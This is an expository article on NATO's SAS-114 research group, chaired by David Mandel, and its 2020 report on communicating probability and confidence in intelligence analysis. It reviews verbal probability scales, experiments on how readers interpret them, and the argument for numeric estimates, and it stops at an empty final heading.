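# David R. Mandel and NATO's SAS-114 group on communicating uncertainty in intelligence

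## The NATO group, Mandel's part in it and its final report

SAS-114 was a NATO research task group that studied how intelligence analysts judge uncertain events and communicate that uncertainty to decision makers. David R. Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist, chaired the group and edited its final report, which NATO published in June 2020. NATO's Science and Technology Organization sets up research task groups so that specialists from several countries can work on a shared defence problem for a few years. The groups produce research and advice, which governments don't have to follow.

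The problem is much older than the group. In March 1951 the American intelligence community issued an estimate of the chances that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. Its key judgement was that readers should regard an attack as a "serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recounts in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other board members what odds they had had in mind when they agreed to the wording. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

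These people knew the text well. About twenty specialists on the Soviet Union, its satellites and Yugoslavia had worked on the draft, the board had overseen its revision, and a committee of agency heads had then approved it. Kent was more troubled that the writers had misunderstood each other than that they had failed to make their meaning clear to the reader. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and he wondered whether the board had spent five months seeming to agree on judgements when its members did not agree at all.

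The story is one participant's recollection, written down more than a decade later. Kent's question could not show whether board members disagreed about Yugoslavia or agreed about it but attached different numbers to the phrase. The episode does show that "serious possibility" was loose enough for someone who thought an attack improbable and someone who thought it very probable to sign the same sentence. Finding out how people read such a phrase requires an experiment in which many readers see the same words and each gives a number.

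### The terms

"Serious possibility" and "likely" are verbal probabilities, words or phrases that express how likely something is. A numeric probability gives the likelihood as a number or a range, such as 70% or 60–80%. Kent's answer to the chairman amounted to a numeric probability of 65%.

Analytic confidence is how well founded an analyst takes a judgement to be. In the opening of Kent's essay, a briefing officer points to a newly photographed airfield and calls it "almost certainly" military. The circumstantial evidence is good, since the only aircraft there are military and the support area looks like those of known bases. The officer then suggests that the country will "probably" lengthen the runways. There is hardly any evidence for this, and the country's leaders may not even have decided. The two judgements differ both in likelihood and in how much evidence supports them. Confidence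 can also differ when likelihood is the same. An analyst might give 75% to one event after months of work on good sources and 75% to another from a general sense of how such governments behave. A decision maker would want to know which was which, partly because the second figure is more likely to change when the next report comes in.

Kent's partial remedy for cases with little evidence was that analysts should reserve the word "possible" for things they could neither rule out nor put odds on, and never modify it. "Serious possibility" broke that rule because the adjective suggested odds that nobody had worked out.

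Kent and Max Foster, a colleague on the board, wanted fixed meanings for the phrases analysts used when they could estimate odds. They first attached numbers to eleven phrases, but gave this up because the evidence did not justify such fine distinctions and readers would not have picked them up from the words. They then started from the numbers and allowed only five grades between certainty and impossibility.

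| Phrase | Central value | Margin, give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

When an agency makes a list like this official, it has a probability scale, which is a set of verbal probabilities in order of likelihood, usually with a numeric range for each. Kent's table never became official. Some colleagues liked it enough to want it inside the back cover of every national estimate. Others laughed at it, and a group whom Kent called the "poets" objected that artificial definitions gave language a false precision. Kent disagreed but conceded that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully a writer defines it. After Foster left, Kent dropped the plan for an agreed vocabulary and settled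 for winning over individual colleagues.

Several agencies have since adopted official scales, which SAS-114 found inadequate. Its criticism extended to analytic practice more generally. Kent and Foster had set their ranges by professional judgement, and much of what analysts learned as good practice in later decades was also based on the recommendations of experienced, respected insiders. Few people tested whether it worked.

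### How the group arose and worked

The NATO work began in December 2014 with an exploratory team, a small group that NATO convenes to decide whether a subject deserves a full group. The research task group started a year later. Its scope grew at Britain's request, and the group later focused on intelligence and changed its name accordingly. An author note in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) gives the older name, "Assessment and Communication of Risk and Uncertainty to Support Decision-Making". The title of the final report drops "risk" and adds "in intelligence". The focus on intelligence also gave the group a definite audience, since intelligence agencies have written standards for expressing uncertainty and can revise them.

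Scientists and practitioners met twice a year. The mix suited the subject because psychologists know how to find out what a reader takes "likely" to mean, but seldom know an agency's drafting rules or what a reviewing officer will approve. Practitioners know both, as well as which findings their colleagues would dismiss as irrelevant outside the laboratory.

Much of the group's research came from projects with their own sponsors. For example, in their note, Ho, Mandel and two co-authors credit grants from the US National Science Foundation, a Canadian defence research project on intelligence collection and analysis, and the British government, and describe the work as a contribution to the NATO team. A finding that people associate with SAS-114 may therefore have come from a study that a few researchers designed and published under their own names.

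The group also held a workshop in Copenhagen, which led to a separate volume of proceedings. The papers dealt with communicating uncertainty, judging the quality of information, and structured analytic techniques, the step-by-step procedures that agencies teach in the hope of reducing bias in an analyst's reasoning. The final report, published in 2020, takes up the same concerns, and "the SAS-114 report" should refer to that volume rather than the proceedings.

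That volume drew on two annotated collections that Daniel Irwin and Mandel published in 2018, one of organisations' standards for expressing probability and the other of their standards for analytic confidence. The group needed these collections because a critic arguing that agencies define the same word differently, or confuse confidence with likelihood, must first compare the official documents.

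### The final report and Mandel's share in it

The final report is an edited collection of twenty chapters in four parts. Each chapter has its own authors, and some chapters reprint or adapt journal papers. A result that appears in both a journal and the report is still one result. Its strength depends on who took part in the original study, what they had to do and how large the effect was, not on its publication by NATO.

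Mandel chaired the group and led its programme of work, edited its report and wrote the preface, and co-authored particular chapters and several of the studies behind them. Only co-authorship makes a claim Mandel's own. Editing the report does not make Mandel responsible for experiments that other members ran, and a chapter Mandel co-wrote is not independent support for Mandel's views.

Mandel chaired the group, had published on its central questions, chose and edited the contributions, and co-wrote some of them. Such overlap is common in specialist research groups, where the people who know most about a subject tend to have views on it. But it makes agreement between a Mandel paper and the final report weak evidence that other researchers, starting from different assumptions, would have reached the same conclusion.

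NATO's System Analysis and Studies (SAS) panel, which oversaw SAS-114, gave the group an excellence award. The award does not commit any agency to the group's proposals.

### The three recommendations and who stands behind them

The executive summary contains three recommendations for intelligence organisations. They should consider using numeric probabilities instead of verbal ones. They should test their analytic methods, including structured analytic techniques, in experiments. They should also track the accuracy of their forecasts, which means recording the probabilities analysts state and later checking them against what happened.

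The word "consider" limits the recommendation on numbers a good deal. An agency could follow the summary's recommendation by seriously examining numeric probabilities, perhaps trying them in a few products, and then going back to words. Mandel and others have argued more firmly for numbers elsewhere, and readers who know those arguments can easily mistake the final report's recommendation for a demand. The caution also fits the situation in 2020, when the case against vague words was much better developed than agencies' experience with using numbers in their daily work.

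Mandel says in the preface that the report is not a consensus document, yet the summary offers recommendations under the group's name. It is therefore unclear how many members would have signed each recommendation, or with what reservations. A group can still make proposals that its work supports without asking every member to approve every sentence, and a volume of twenty separately authored chapters could hardly have been published otherwise. But given the preface, the report cannot be read as unanimous advice from experts in several NATO countries that their agencies should switch to numbers.

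A finding in a chapter belongs to whoever wrote that chapter. The three recommendations belong to the final report, and it is fair to call them the group's as long as this doesn't imply that every member endorsed them. NATO published the volume and hosted the group, so it is accurate to write "a NATO research group recommended" but not "NATO recommends".

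## Agency scales of probability words and how they fail

Kent never got a single table adopted, but agencies now have several. They intend a probability scale to work in three steps. An analyst judges how likely an event is, say 70%. The analyst then finds the range that contains 70% and writes its phrase, "likely". A reader with the same table turns "likely" back into the range. The reader can recover only the range, not the 70%, and only by consulting the table and ignoring the everyday meaning of "likely".

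Irwin and Mandel compared the scales of many organisations in "Variants of Vague Verbiage", a chapter of the final report. NATO's scale comes from AJP-2.1, its doctrine for intelligence procedures. The American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the analytic standard of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The British scale is the Probability Yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA).

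| NATO (AJP-2.1, 2016) | United States (ICD 203, 2015) | United Kingdom (PHIA yardstick) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly unlikely: under 10% | Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: 0–5% |
| | Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Unlikely: 10–40% | Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| Even chance: 40–60% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% |
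| Likely: 60–90% | Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely, probable: 55–75% |
| | Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Highly likely: over 90% | Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% |

The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (March 2025) has the same seven phrases and nearly the same numbers. Most of the limits are now approximate, 0% and 100% are excluded, and "realistic possibility" stops just short of 50%. In the United States, the 2015 directive appears to be still in force, and the doctoral thesis *A Multiple Case Study* (2026) describes analysts as still working with estimative language. A standards catalogue lists NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (2016) as inactive and also lists a restricted edition from May 2022, so outsiders can't tell whether NATO has kept the five ranges.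 A draft of the doctrine describes it as mainly for NATO forces, and Britain and the United States have kept national scales alongside it.

Suppose an analyst puts an event at 42%. NATO would call that an "even chance", the Americans "unlikely" and the British a "realistic possibility". A reader of the American report would take "unlikely" to mean 25–35% using the British table or 10–40% using NATO's, and both ranges exclude 42%. For some phrases, the agencies' ranges don't overlap at all. "Highly likely" means over 90% for NATO and 80–90% for Britain, and "highly unlikely" has the same problem. When Ho and colleagues compared the American scale with an older British one from Defence Intelligence, they found different numbers for every phrase. Agencies could prevent this confusion by attaching their own table to each report, provided that readers used it.

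### Faults in the ranges

A scale can also fail within one agency. In both the American and NATO scales, adjacent ranges share an end point, so 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely" in the American one, and 40% is both "unlikely" and an "even chance" in NATO's. A rule for borderline cases would fix this small fault.

The British yardstick instead has six gaps of five points each, so 30% of the scale has no phrase. An analyst who thinks an event is 52% or 92% likely has to shift the estimate before reporting it. Analysts who think in steps of five points lose very little, because the limits of each range are multiples of five. The exception is 50%, which in the current version lies outside "realistic possibility" and five points below "likely".

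Wide categories are a bigger problem. NATO's "unlikely" covers both 10% and 40%, so a threat could become four times as probable from one report to the next without the wording changing. Rounding to such broad ranges also makes forecasts measurably less accurate.

The problem is most serious for very small chances. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, the expected loss is 1,000 lives at a chance of one in a hundred and a tenth of a life at one in a million. NATO's phrase for both chances is "highly unlikely" and Britain's is "remote chance". The American scale starts at 1%, so it has no phrase for the smaller chance. Analysts will often lack the evidence to tell such chances apart, but when they do have it, for example from long accident records, they can't express the difference in the permitted words.

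### Faults in the words

A scale requires analysts to give up their own vocabularies, which are large and personal. In 2008 Wallsten, Shlomi and Ting asked 119 CIA analysts to list and rank the phrases they used for probability. The analysts then applied their phrases to 101 pictures of a spinner whose red share ranged from 0% to 100%. The average analyst had eight phrases and used them fairly consistently. But the group listed 170 distinct phrases, and even the most common, "likely" and "unlikely", each appeared on only about 70 lists.

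*Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) describes that study and reports a shorter one with 26 analysts from a British intelligence organisation. Each analyst saw 11 circles, ranging from 0% to 100% black in steps of ten percentage points, and described in words the chance of a pointer landing on black. The final report gives the number of unique phrases as 145 in one chapter and 160 in another. Both figures appear in Dhami's paper, where the full total is 160 and merging variants such as "certain" and "certainly" reduces it to 145. But both totals are sums over the 11 circles, so they count a phrase again at every level where somebody used it, and "possible" counts six times. Dhami's lists contain 117 different wordings before any merging, which is a better measure of the variety of language.

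The analysts used "possible" for anything from 10% to 60%, "unlikely" for 10–40% and "likely" for 60–80%. None of them used either of the American phrases for even odds, or "realistic possibility", which at the time covered a quarter of Defence Intelligence's scale. Everyone could see the true chance on the spinner, so the differences came from the choice of words rather than from disagreement about the facts. But analysts can't see the odds of a real event such as a coup, and the sample was small, with 26 people from one organisation.

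The American directive treats the two phrases in each category as interchangeable, but Dhami's analysts mostly did not. For example, their upper limit was 90% for "probable" but 80% for "likely". However, Ho and colleagues found that 34 Canadian analysts gave "likely" and "probably" almost the same meaning, with average best-fitting values of 69% and 70%.

The Canadian answers also suggest that people can give nearly the same meaning to phrases that an agency keeps apart. "Very likely" averaged 82.9% and "almost certainly" 83.5%, although both the American scale and the Defence Intelligence scale put them in separate categories. An analyst who moves from one to the other can't count on even another analyst noticing the difference. "Remote chance" averaged 23% and "very unlikely" 19%, the reverse of the American order, but the answers for "remote chance" varied so much that a few people may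 have misread the task, so the reversal shouldn't carry much weight.

Finally, analysts can use words that aren't on the scale. "Could", "may" and "might" convey only that an event is possible. "The group could attack this year" is true whether the probability is 2% or 90%, and no outcome would prove it wrong. The UK government warns analysts against using "might" this way and recommends the yardstick instead. Yet the yardstick's own "realistic possibility" resembles the "serious possibility" that caused Kent trouble in 1951. Alan Barnes banned it from a Canadian military intelligence unit because it combines two probability terms. The British phrase at least has an official range, but that is little help to readers who don't know it.

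### Whether readers recover the range

Subject matter also affects how people read a phrase. Mandel (2015), whose results Dhami summarises, found that a combined sample of analysts and students gave the same phrases higher numbers when they described a military operation failing than when they described it succeeding. A table with one range per phrase can't allow for this. The same work also found some support for using words, since the students' readings of a Canadian unit's phrases corresponded well, on average, to the meanings the unit intended. But averages can hide a lot of disagreement. If half the readers take a phrase to mean 50% and half take it to mean 90%, the average is 70%, even though no reader gave that number.

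The best test of whether a table reduces the disagreement comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses phrases such as "very likely" and publishes a table that converts them to probabilities. An international study by Budescu and colleagues (2014) measured how much each reader's range for a phrase overlapped with the official one. The average overlap was 18.5% for readers who had the table and 33.6% for readers who saw the numbers next to the phrase.

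Wintle and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with the American intelligence scale. They recruited 924 adults online and showed them eight statements from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of what the report writers meant. One group had no guide, a second could click on a link to the scale, a third could hover over the phrase to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the phrase.

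Their measure of overlap gave readers lower scores for interpreting a term more narrowly than the official range, even when they stayed within its limits. The official range for "likely" is 55–80%, so a reader who took it to mean 60–75% scored only 60%. In 2021, Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the data in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, using the share of the reader's range that lay inside the official one, which gives the same reader 100%.

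| What readers had | Average share of reader's range inside the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | 51% | 60% |
| Link to the table | 60% | 67% |
| Range on hovering | 60% | 68% |
| Range in brackets | 82% | 83% |

Scores rose under the more lenient measure, but the order of the formats stayed much the same, so the original finding didn't depend on strict scoring. Agencies' usual practice is closest to the link format, which improved overlap by only nine points over no guide. "Unlikely" scored worst of the four phrases.

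The participants were members of the public in a single online session, and a minister who reads such reports every week might learn the table better. Missing answers also reduced the sample, and the degrees of freedom in the analysis imply that only about 480 people were included in the comparison of overlap. Readers given the brackets scored high partly because they had the answer in front of them, but it is still useful to know that most of them used it.

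Mandel and Irwin nevertheless hesitate to recommend brackets. A reader who sees "likely [55–80%]" may take the range as the analyst's own uncertainty about this particular event, when it only defines the word. An analyst whose real range is 75–85% would then give the reader the wrong numbers. In a later experiment on the NATO scale, with 1,202 online participants, they found better agreement with brackets, or with numeric ranges alone, than with words alone.

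### Scales fitted to ordinary usage

The main alternative to abandoning words is to find out what people already mean by them and set the ranges to match. Ho and colleagues did this with 34 Canadian analysts, who rated how well each of 11 numbers, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, could stand in for each phrase. Each analyst's ratings for a phrase form a curve that is higher where the numbers fit the phrase better. The researchers averaged the curves for each phrase and put the boundary between neighbouring phrases where their averaged curves crossed. They then checked the resulting scale against how a separate group of 27 British analysts interpreted the phrases.

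On average, the fitted ranges captured 79% of the British analysts' readings, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for the Defence Intelligence scale. For most phrases, the analysts' readings matched the American scale better than their own country's. A simpler scale, based only on each person's best number for a phrase, captured 58% of them, so the gain came from measuring each phrase's whole spread of meaning.

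The climate results are in some ways more impressive. Ho and colleagues built a scale from American readers' interpretations of four IPCC phrases and tested it on British and Australian readers, who had the official table in front of them. The official ranges contained 27% of the British readers' best estimates and 25% of the Australians'. The fitted ranges, which these readers had never seen, contained 50% and 45%. It seems easier to fit a scale to how readers already interpret the phrases than to get them to adopt the official ranges.

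Fitting a scale to ordinary usage is a serious option for an agency that won't use numbers. It takes few resources and doesn't require analysts to change how they write. But the intelligence result comes from a small sample of analysts, and decision makers may understand the phrases differently. When the researchers dropped the most extreme phrases, the American scale did about as well as the fitted one, so much of the fitted scale's advantage over it came from those phrases. Fitting also preserves the vagueness of ordinary speech. In the fitted climate scale, "very likely" begins at 75%, so a scientist who is 97% sure has no phrase that conveys it. Ho and colleagues don't expect any scale to suit every subject, and they recommend combining phrases with numbers where the evidence doesn't justify numbers alone.

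The British yardstick may already have some of these benefits. The UK government says that its terms and ranges are informed by academic research and are as close as possible to an average reader's understanding, though the guidance names no studies. The yardstick matches analysts' usage fairly well in the middle of the scale. Dhami's analysts used "highly unlikely" for 10% and 20% and "highly likely" for 80% and 90%, which are exactly the yardstick's limits for those terms. The match is worse at the ends. The British analysts in Ho's study gave "remote chance" an average value of 17%, compared with at most about 5% on the yardstick, and "almost certainly" 89%, compared with at least about 95%. Testing the present yardstick on the officials who read British assessments would give better evidence than these small samples of analysts.

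### Combining several judgements

Even a scale that everyone understood would leave a problem when a conclusion depends on several judgements at once. An example in the final report has four independent events, all of which must happen for some outcome to occur. Their probabilities are 75%, 10%, 70% and 1%. Because the events are independent, the chance of all four is the product:

0.75 × 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.000525, or 5.25 in 10,000.

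In the American vocabulary, the same four judgements are "likely", "very unlikely", "likely" and "almost no chance". A reader can't multiply words, and turning them back into ranges helps only a little, because the highest possible product is more than forty times the lowest. The lower limits give 0.55 × 0.05 × 0.55 × 0.01, or about 1.5 in 10,000, and the upper limits give 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.05, or 64 in 10,000.

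Those are the extremes, and four estimates will rarely all lie at the same end of their ranges. A reader might reasonably take the midpoints instead, but that gives about 17 in 10,000, more than three times the analyst's figure. Most of the error comes from "almost no chance", whose midpoint is 3% when the analyst meant 1%. If the analyst did the multiplication instead, no permitted phrase would cover the result, because the American scale starts at 1% and even 64 in 10,000 is less than that.

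## The recommendation to use numbers, the objections and the response

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a plan for Cuban exiles to land at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. Among themselves they put the chance of success at about 30%, but their written report to President Kennedy called it "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, expected people to read the phrase as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) retells the story from a 1979 history of the invasion. Writing "30%" would have prevented the misunderstanding, though the landing might still have gone ahead.

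### What the group and Mandel propose

The final report recommends only that agencies consider using numbers. Mandel's other writings go further. *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science* (2015), by Dhami, Mandel and colleagues, advised the intelligence community to look for better ways of using verbal probabilities and also to explore numeric ones "wherever feasible". Mandel's 2019 conference paper recommended that agencies use numbers wherever feasible.

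*Words or numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) makes the most practical proposal, that analysts should by default give a numeric range of their own choosing. An analyst might write "65–75%" about one event and "40–80%" about another. These figures describe the event itself, unlike the range in brackets after an official phrase. Dhami and Mandel accept that it is harder to get numbers from analysts and that some readers handle them badly. They argue that training can reduce both problems, whereas vagueness is inherent in words. This slightly understates how well words can work, since fitting a scale of phrases to ordinary usage does reduce misunderstanding, although the scale's categories are still broad.

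Irwin and Mandel concede in the final report that words are enough when a reader needs only a rough indication. An official deciding which of ten reports to open first doesn't need to know whether a coup is 60% or 70% likely, though someone deciding whether to evacuate an embassy might.

The evidence on understanding favours numbers. Mandel and Irwin found in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021) that numbers improved agreement with the NATO scale and helped readers tell low probabilities from high ones. In *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (2021), Mandel and colleagues asked people to average and multiply probabilities in four experiments, one of them with intelligence analysts. People did better with single numbers than with words, but no better with ranges than with words. Dhami and Mandel's default would therefore do little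 to help a reader combine several judgements unless the analyst also gave a best estimate within each range.

### Whether analysts can be that precise

Mark Lowenthal, who spent three decades in American intelligence and wrote a leading textbook on it, asked how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, other than in reflecting greater conviction. If there is no other difference, the finer detail in an analyst's estimate is noise, and rounding it off should do no harm and might even help by curbing overconfidence.

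Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The forecasts came from 1,832 volunteers and covered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Most of the volunteers had a degree, but they were not a representative sample of professional analysts.

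The researchers first gave each forecast a Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category and scored it again. On the official American scale, for example, 60% and 70% are both "likely", so both become 67.5%. The table gives the average percentage by which scores got worse. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers, whom the project picked each year.

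| Categories | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Trained groups | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official American scale | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 0.5% | 3.3% | 40.4% |
| Three equal categories | 11.8% | 5.9% | 17.8% | 236.1% |
| Two equal categories | 31.4% | 15.0% | 48.6% | 562.0% |

The three categories represent low, moderate and high confidence when readers treat these as levels of likelihood. The two categories represent phrases such as "we judge", which convey little more than that the analyst thinks something is probably true.

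The extra detail does carry information, but the official scale loses very little of it. The average score rises by 0.7%, from 0.153 to about 0.154. The scale does better than seven equal categories for the best forecasters because its end categories are narrow. If a forecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding to the middle of the lowest of seven equal categories, about 7%, raises it to 0.005, more than twelve times as much. Both scores are excellent, and the large percentage losses for superforecasters partly reflect how small their errors were to begin with. Their median loss on the official scale was only 1.7%.

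Lowenthal's question can also be answered with arithmetic. For events that happen seven times in ten, a forecaster who always says 70% will have an average Brier score of 0.21, and one who always says 60% will average 0.22 (lower is better). The difference is small for any single report but could matter to an agency that makes thousands of judgements a year.

The worry about overconfidence has some support. When the researchers used seven equal categories, rounding the most extreme forecasts improved the median score of all forecasters by 0.5% but made the superforecasters' median 32% worse. Vague categories can therefore limit weaker forecasters' overconfidence, but they make the best forecasters less accurate. Numerical forecasts also don't have to be very precise. About half of all the forecasts were multiples of ten percentage points, and another quarter were multiples of five.

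The tournament doesn't show how precise analysts can be on every kind of question. On average, participants made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed, and no question ran for many years. The questions also didn't cover present facts, such as whether a government is secretly building a weapon. Friedman and colleagues expect judgements about the present to support at least as much precision, but had no data to check this. Their method also assumes that readers who see "likely" will take it to mean the midpoint of the official range, and many don't. For an agency with a scale like the American one, the fact that readers misunderstand the words is therefore a better reason to use numbers than the accuracy lost in rounding.

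### Whether numbers imply false rigour

The National Intelligence Council, which produces US intelligence agencies' joint estimates, said in 2007 that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". A reader who sees 70% may assume it came from a statistical model when it was only an experienced analyst's opinion.

A deeper version of the objection is that a unique event has no probability to report. John Stuart Mill thought probability estimates had no real value without large amounts of reliable data, and John Maynard Keynes wrote of such matters that "we simply do not know". Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) give the Bayesian reply that a probability expresses a person's degree of belief. On this view, an analyst can give a probability, good or bad, for Greece leaving the euro without imagining the event repeated many times. An analyst who says 70% is indifferent between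 a prize if Greece leaves and the same prize for drawing a red ball from an urn in which 70 of the 100 balls are red.

Numerical probabilities can be publicly tested for calibration. If only 40% of the events an analyst rates as 70% likely happen, something is wrong with the analyst's judgement, although no single outcome can show that a 70% forecast was wrong.

The objection also applies to probability scales. An agency that defines "likely" as 55–80% has already put numbers on subjective opinions, but made the numbers harder to see. Someone who believes that unique events have no probabilities should reject the scale too. The psychological worry remains, however, because readers may well trust a figure more than a word. Agencies could reduce this risk by using ranges or round numbers and by explaining what the estimate is based on.

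### Preferences, risk-taking and blame

Another objection is that readers don't want numbers. In research outside intelligence, Erev and Cohen's *Verbal versus Numerical Probabilities* (1990) described a "preference paradox", in which people tend to prefer words when they give a probability and numbers when they receive one. In *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (2023), Irwin and Mandel asked 41 intelligence analysts and a larger sample of non-experts about their preferences. Most of the non-experts preferred numbers, while the analysts split about equally. Most people in both groups thought numbers were more informative. These results undermine the claim that readers are generally hostile to numbers. But the analysts were few, and they aren't the ministers and commanders who read finished reports, so the study doesn't establish what those readers want.

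Some critics fear that numbers will make leaders reckless by making risky decisions seem carefully calculated. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this in survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numeric assessments were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information than those who received verbal ones. Perhaps readers find a stated 30% chance of failure harder to overlook than a phrase they can interpret optimistically.

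The same experiments also found that when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers magnified their overconfidence, especially among those who were worst at estimating. This fits the tournament result that coarse categories did the least harm to untrained people's forecasts. It is a reason to train analysts before asking them for numbers, and Friedman and colleagues suggest that such training might correct the bias. Participants were answering survey questions about an imagined operation rather than deciding whether to send troops, but the use of security professionals makes the evidence more relevant than most work in this field.

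Analysts may care more about blame than about any of this. An analyst who writes "20%" instead of "unlikely" can't argue afterwards about what the estimate meant. But in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty* (2018), Jenkins and colleagues found that when an event a forecaster had thought improbable happened, the forecaster lost less credibility if they had used a number.

Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, ran two experiments and found the same benefit from numbers for low-probability forecasts that turned out badly. For low-probability forecasts that turned out well, words earned more credibility than numbers, and for high-probability forecasts the format made no difference. Their explanation is that words convey advice more clearly than numbers do. "It's unlikely" encourages listeners to act as if the event won't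 happen, while "There's a 20% chance" leaves the decision to them. A speaker who uses words therefore gets more credit when the event doesn't happen and more blame when it does.

This makes the defence of numbers weaker than Jenkins's result alone suggests. Numbers protect an analyst when an improbable disaster happens, which is probably when protection matters most, but words do better in the far more common case where no disaster happens. Collins and Mandel conclude that experts should separate forecasts from advice, using numbers for the forecast and reasoned argument for the advice. That suits intelligence services, which are supposed to inform policy without making it.

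### Confidence levels and intervals

The final report makes a parallel proposal about analytic confidence. NATO has three levels of confidence. Analysts should express high confidence when good information from several kinds of collection allows a clear judgement. Moderate confidence is for evidence that is open to several interpretations, or is credible but uncorroborated. Low confidence is for fragmentary information or sources of doubtful reliability.

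The final report finds such confidence levels unclear. The definitions don't explain which level applies when an analyst has one excellent source, or plentiful but conflicting evidence. They also implicitly bring in likelihood by referring to "clear judgement". Someone who has inspected a fair coin can be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50%, even though the evidence allows no clear judgement about the next toss.

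In April 2013 Representative Doug Lamborn read out a sentence from a Defense Intelligence Agency report at a congressional hearing. The agency had "moderate confidence" that North Korea had nuclear weapons it could deliver by ballistic missile, although their reliability would be low. This could mean that North Korea probably had such weapons, that it might have them, or that the agency had middling evidence for its conclusion but hadn't said how likely that conclusion was. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said later that day that the statement did not represent the view of the whole intelligence community. Because the phrase was ambiguous, it was also unclear what the agencies disagreed about.

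American rules forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, but readers may still confuse the two. The 2017 American assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election printed the official list of probability phrases but used none of them in its key judgements. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Many readers will have taken this to mean that the National Security Agency thought it less likely. In Irwin and Mandel's 2023 experiments, both analysts and non-experts confused confidence with likelihood. Changing the confidence level should mainly have changed the width of the range people gave, but it had a greater effect on where they placed their estimate.

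Analysts can instead put a numeric interval around the estimate. Suppose two analysts both give an event a 75% chance, but one gives a 95% interval of 55–95% and the other gives one of 65–85%. The second analyst seems to have a firmer basis for the figure, and a reader can see how much firmer by comparing the intervals.

But it isn't obvious what the analyst is 95% sure of. The interval would be easy to understand if 75% were the success rate of a type of missile, because there is a long-run rate that the analyst doesn't know exactly, and more test launches would narrow the range. A coup next year will either happen or not, so there is no long-run rate between 55% and 95%, and no outcome can fall inside or outside the interval. If 75% is the analyst's degree of belief, it is odd for the analyst to be unsure what it is. The interval also makes no difference to someone who must make a single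 bet now. Both analysts should accept the same odds, because averaging over uncertainty about a probability gives one probability.

The interval could instead show the spread of opinion among competent colleagues, or how far the estimate might move as evidence comes in. These can differ, because experts may agree closely today about an event but all change their minds after seeing a new satellite image. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Friedman and Zeckhauser separated these two factors and the reliability of the evidence, and found that each influenced national security professionals' decisions differently.

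Stating how far new information might move the estimate is the more useful choice for a reader who can wait. In an example from the final report, the probability is 70% now, with a 50% chance that new information will raise it to 90%. These figures limit what can happen in the other half of cases. A coherent analyst's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates the analyst expects to hold later, so

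0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × *x* = 70%, which gives *x* = 50%.

The 50% follows from the numbers in the final report's example, though the report does not state it. An analyst who expected the estimate either to rise to 90% or to stay at 70% should already say 80%.

The gain from waiting depends on the decision. Suppose an operation is worth one unit if the judgement is right and loses two if it is wrong. Acting now, with a 70% chance that the judgement is right, has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1. Suppose instead that the decision maker waits, and the estimate is equally likely to rise to 90% or fall to 50%. At 90% the operation is worth 0.7, and at 50% the decision maker calls it off and gets nothing. The average is 0.35, so waiting is better unless the delay reduces the operation's value by more than 0.25. If nothing could change the 70% estimate, waiting would have no value. A decision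 maker who is told only "moderate confidence" can't work out whether to wait.

Agencies could test such statements if analysts named the information they expected and the date by which they expected it. The agencies could then check how often later estimates moved as far as the analysts had thought they might. This would mean more work for analysts, and those who find it hard to state one probability are unlikely to welcome having to state three.

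### How agencies and practitioners have responded

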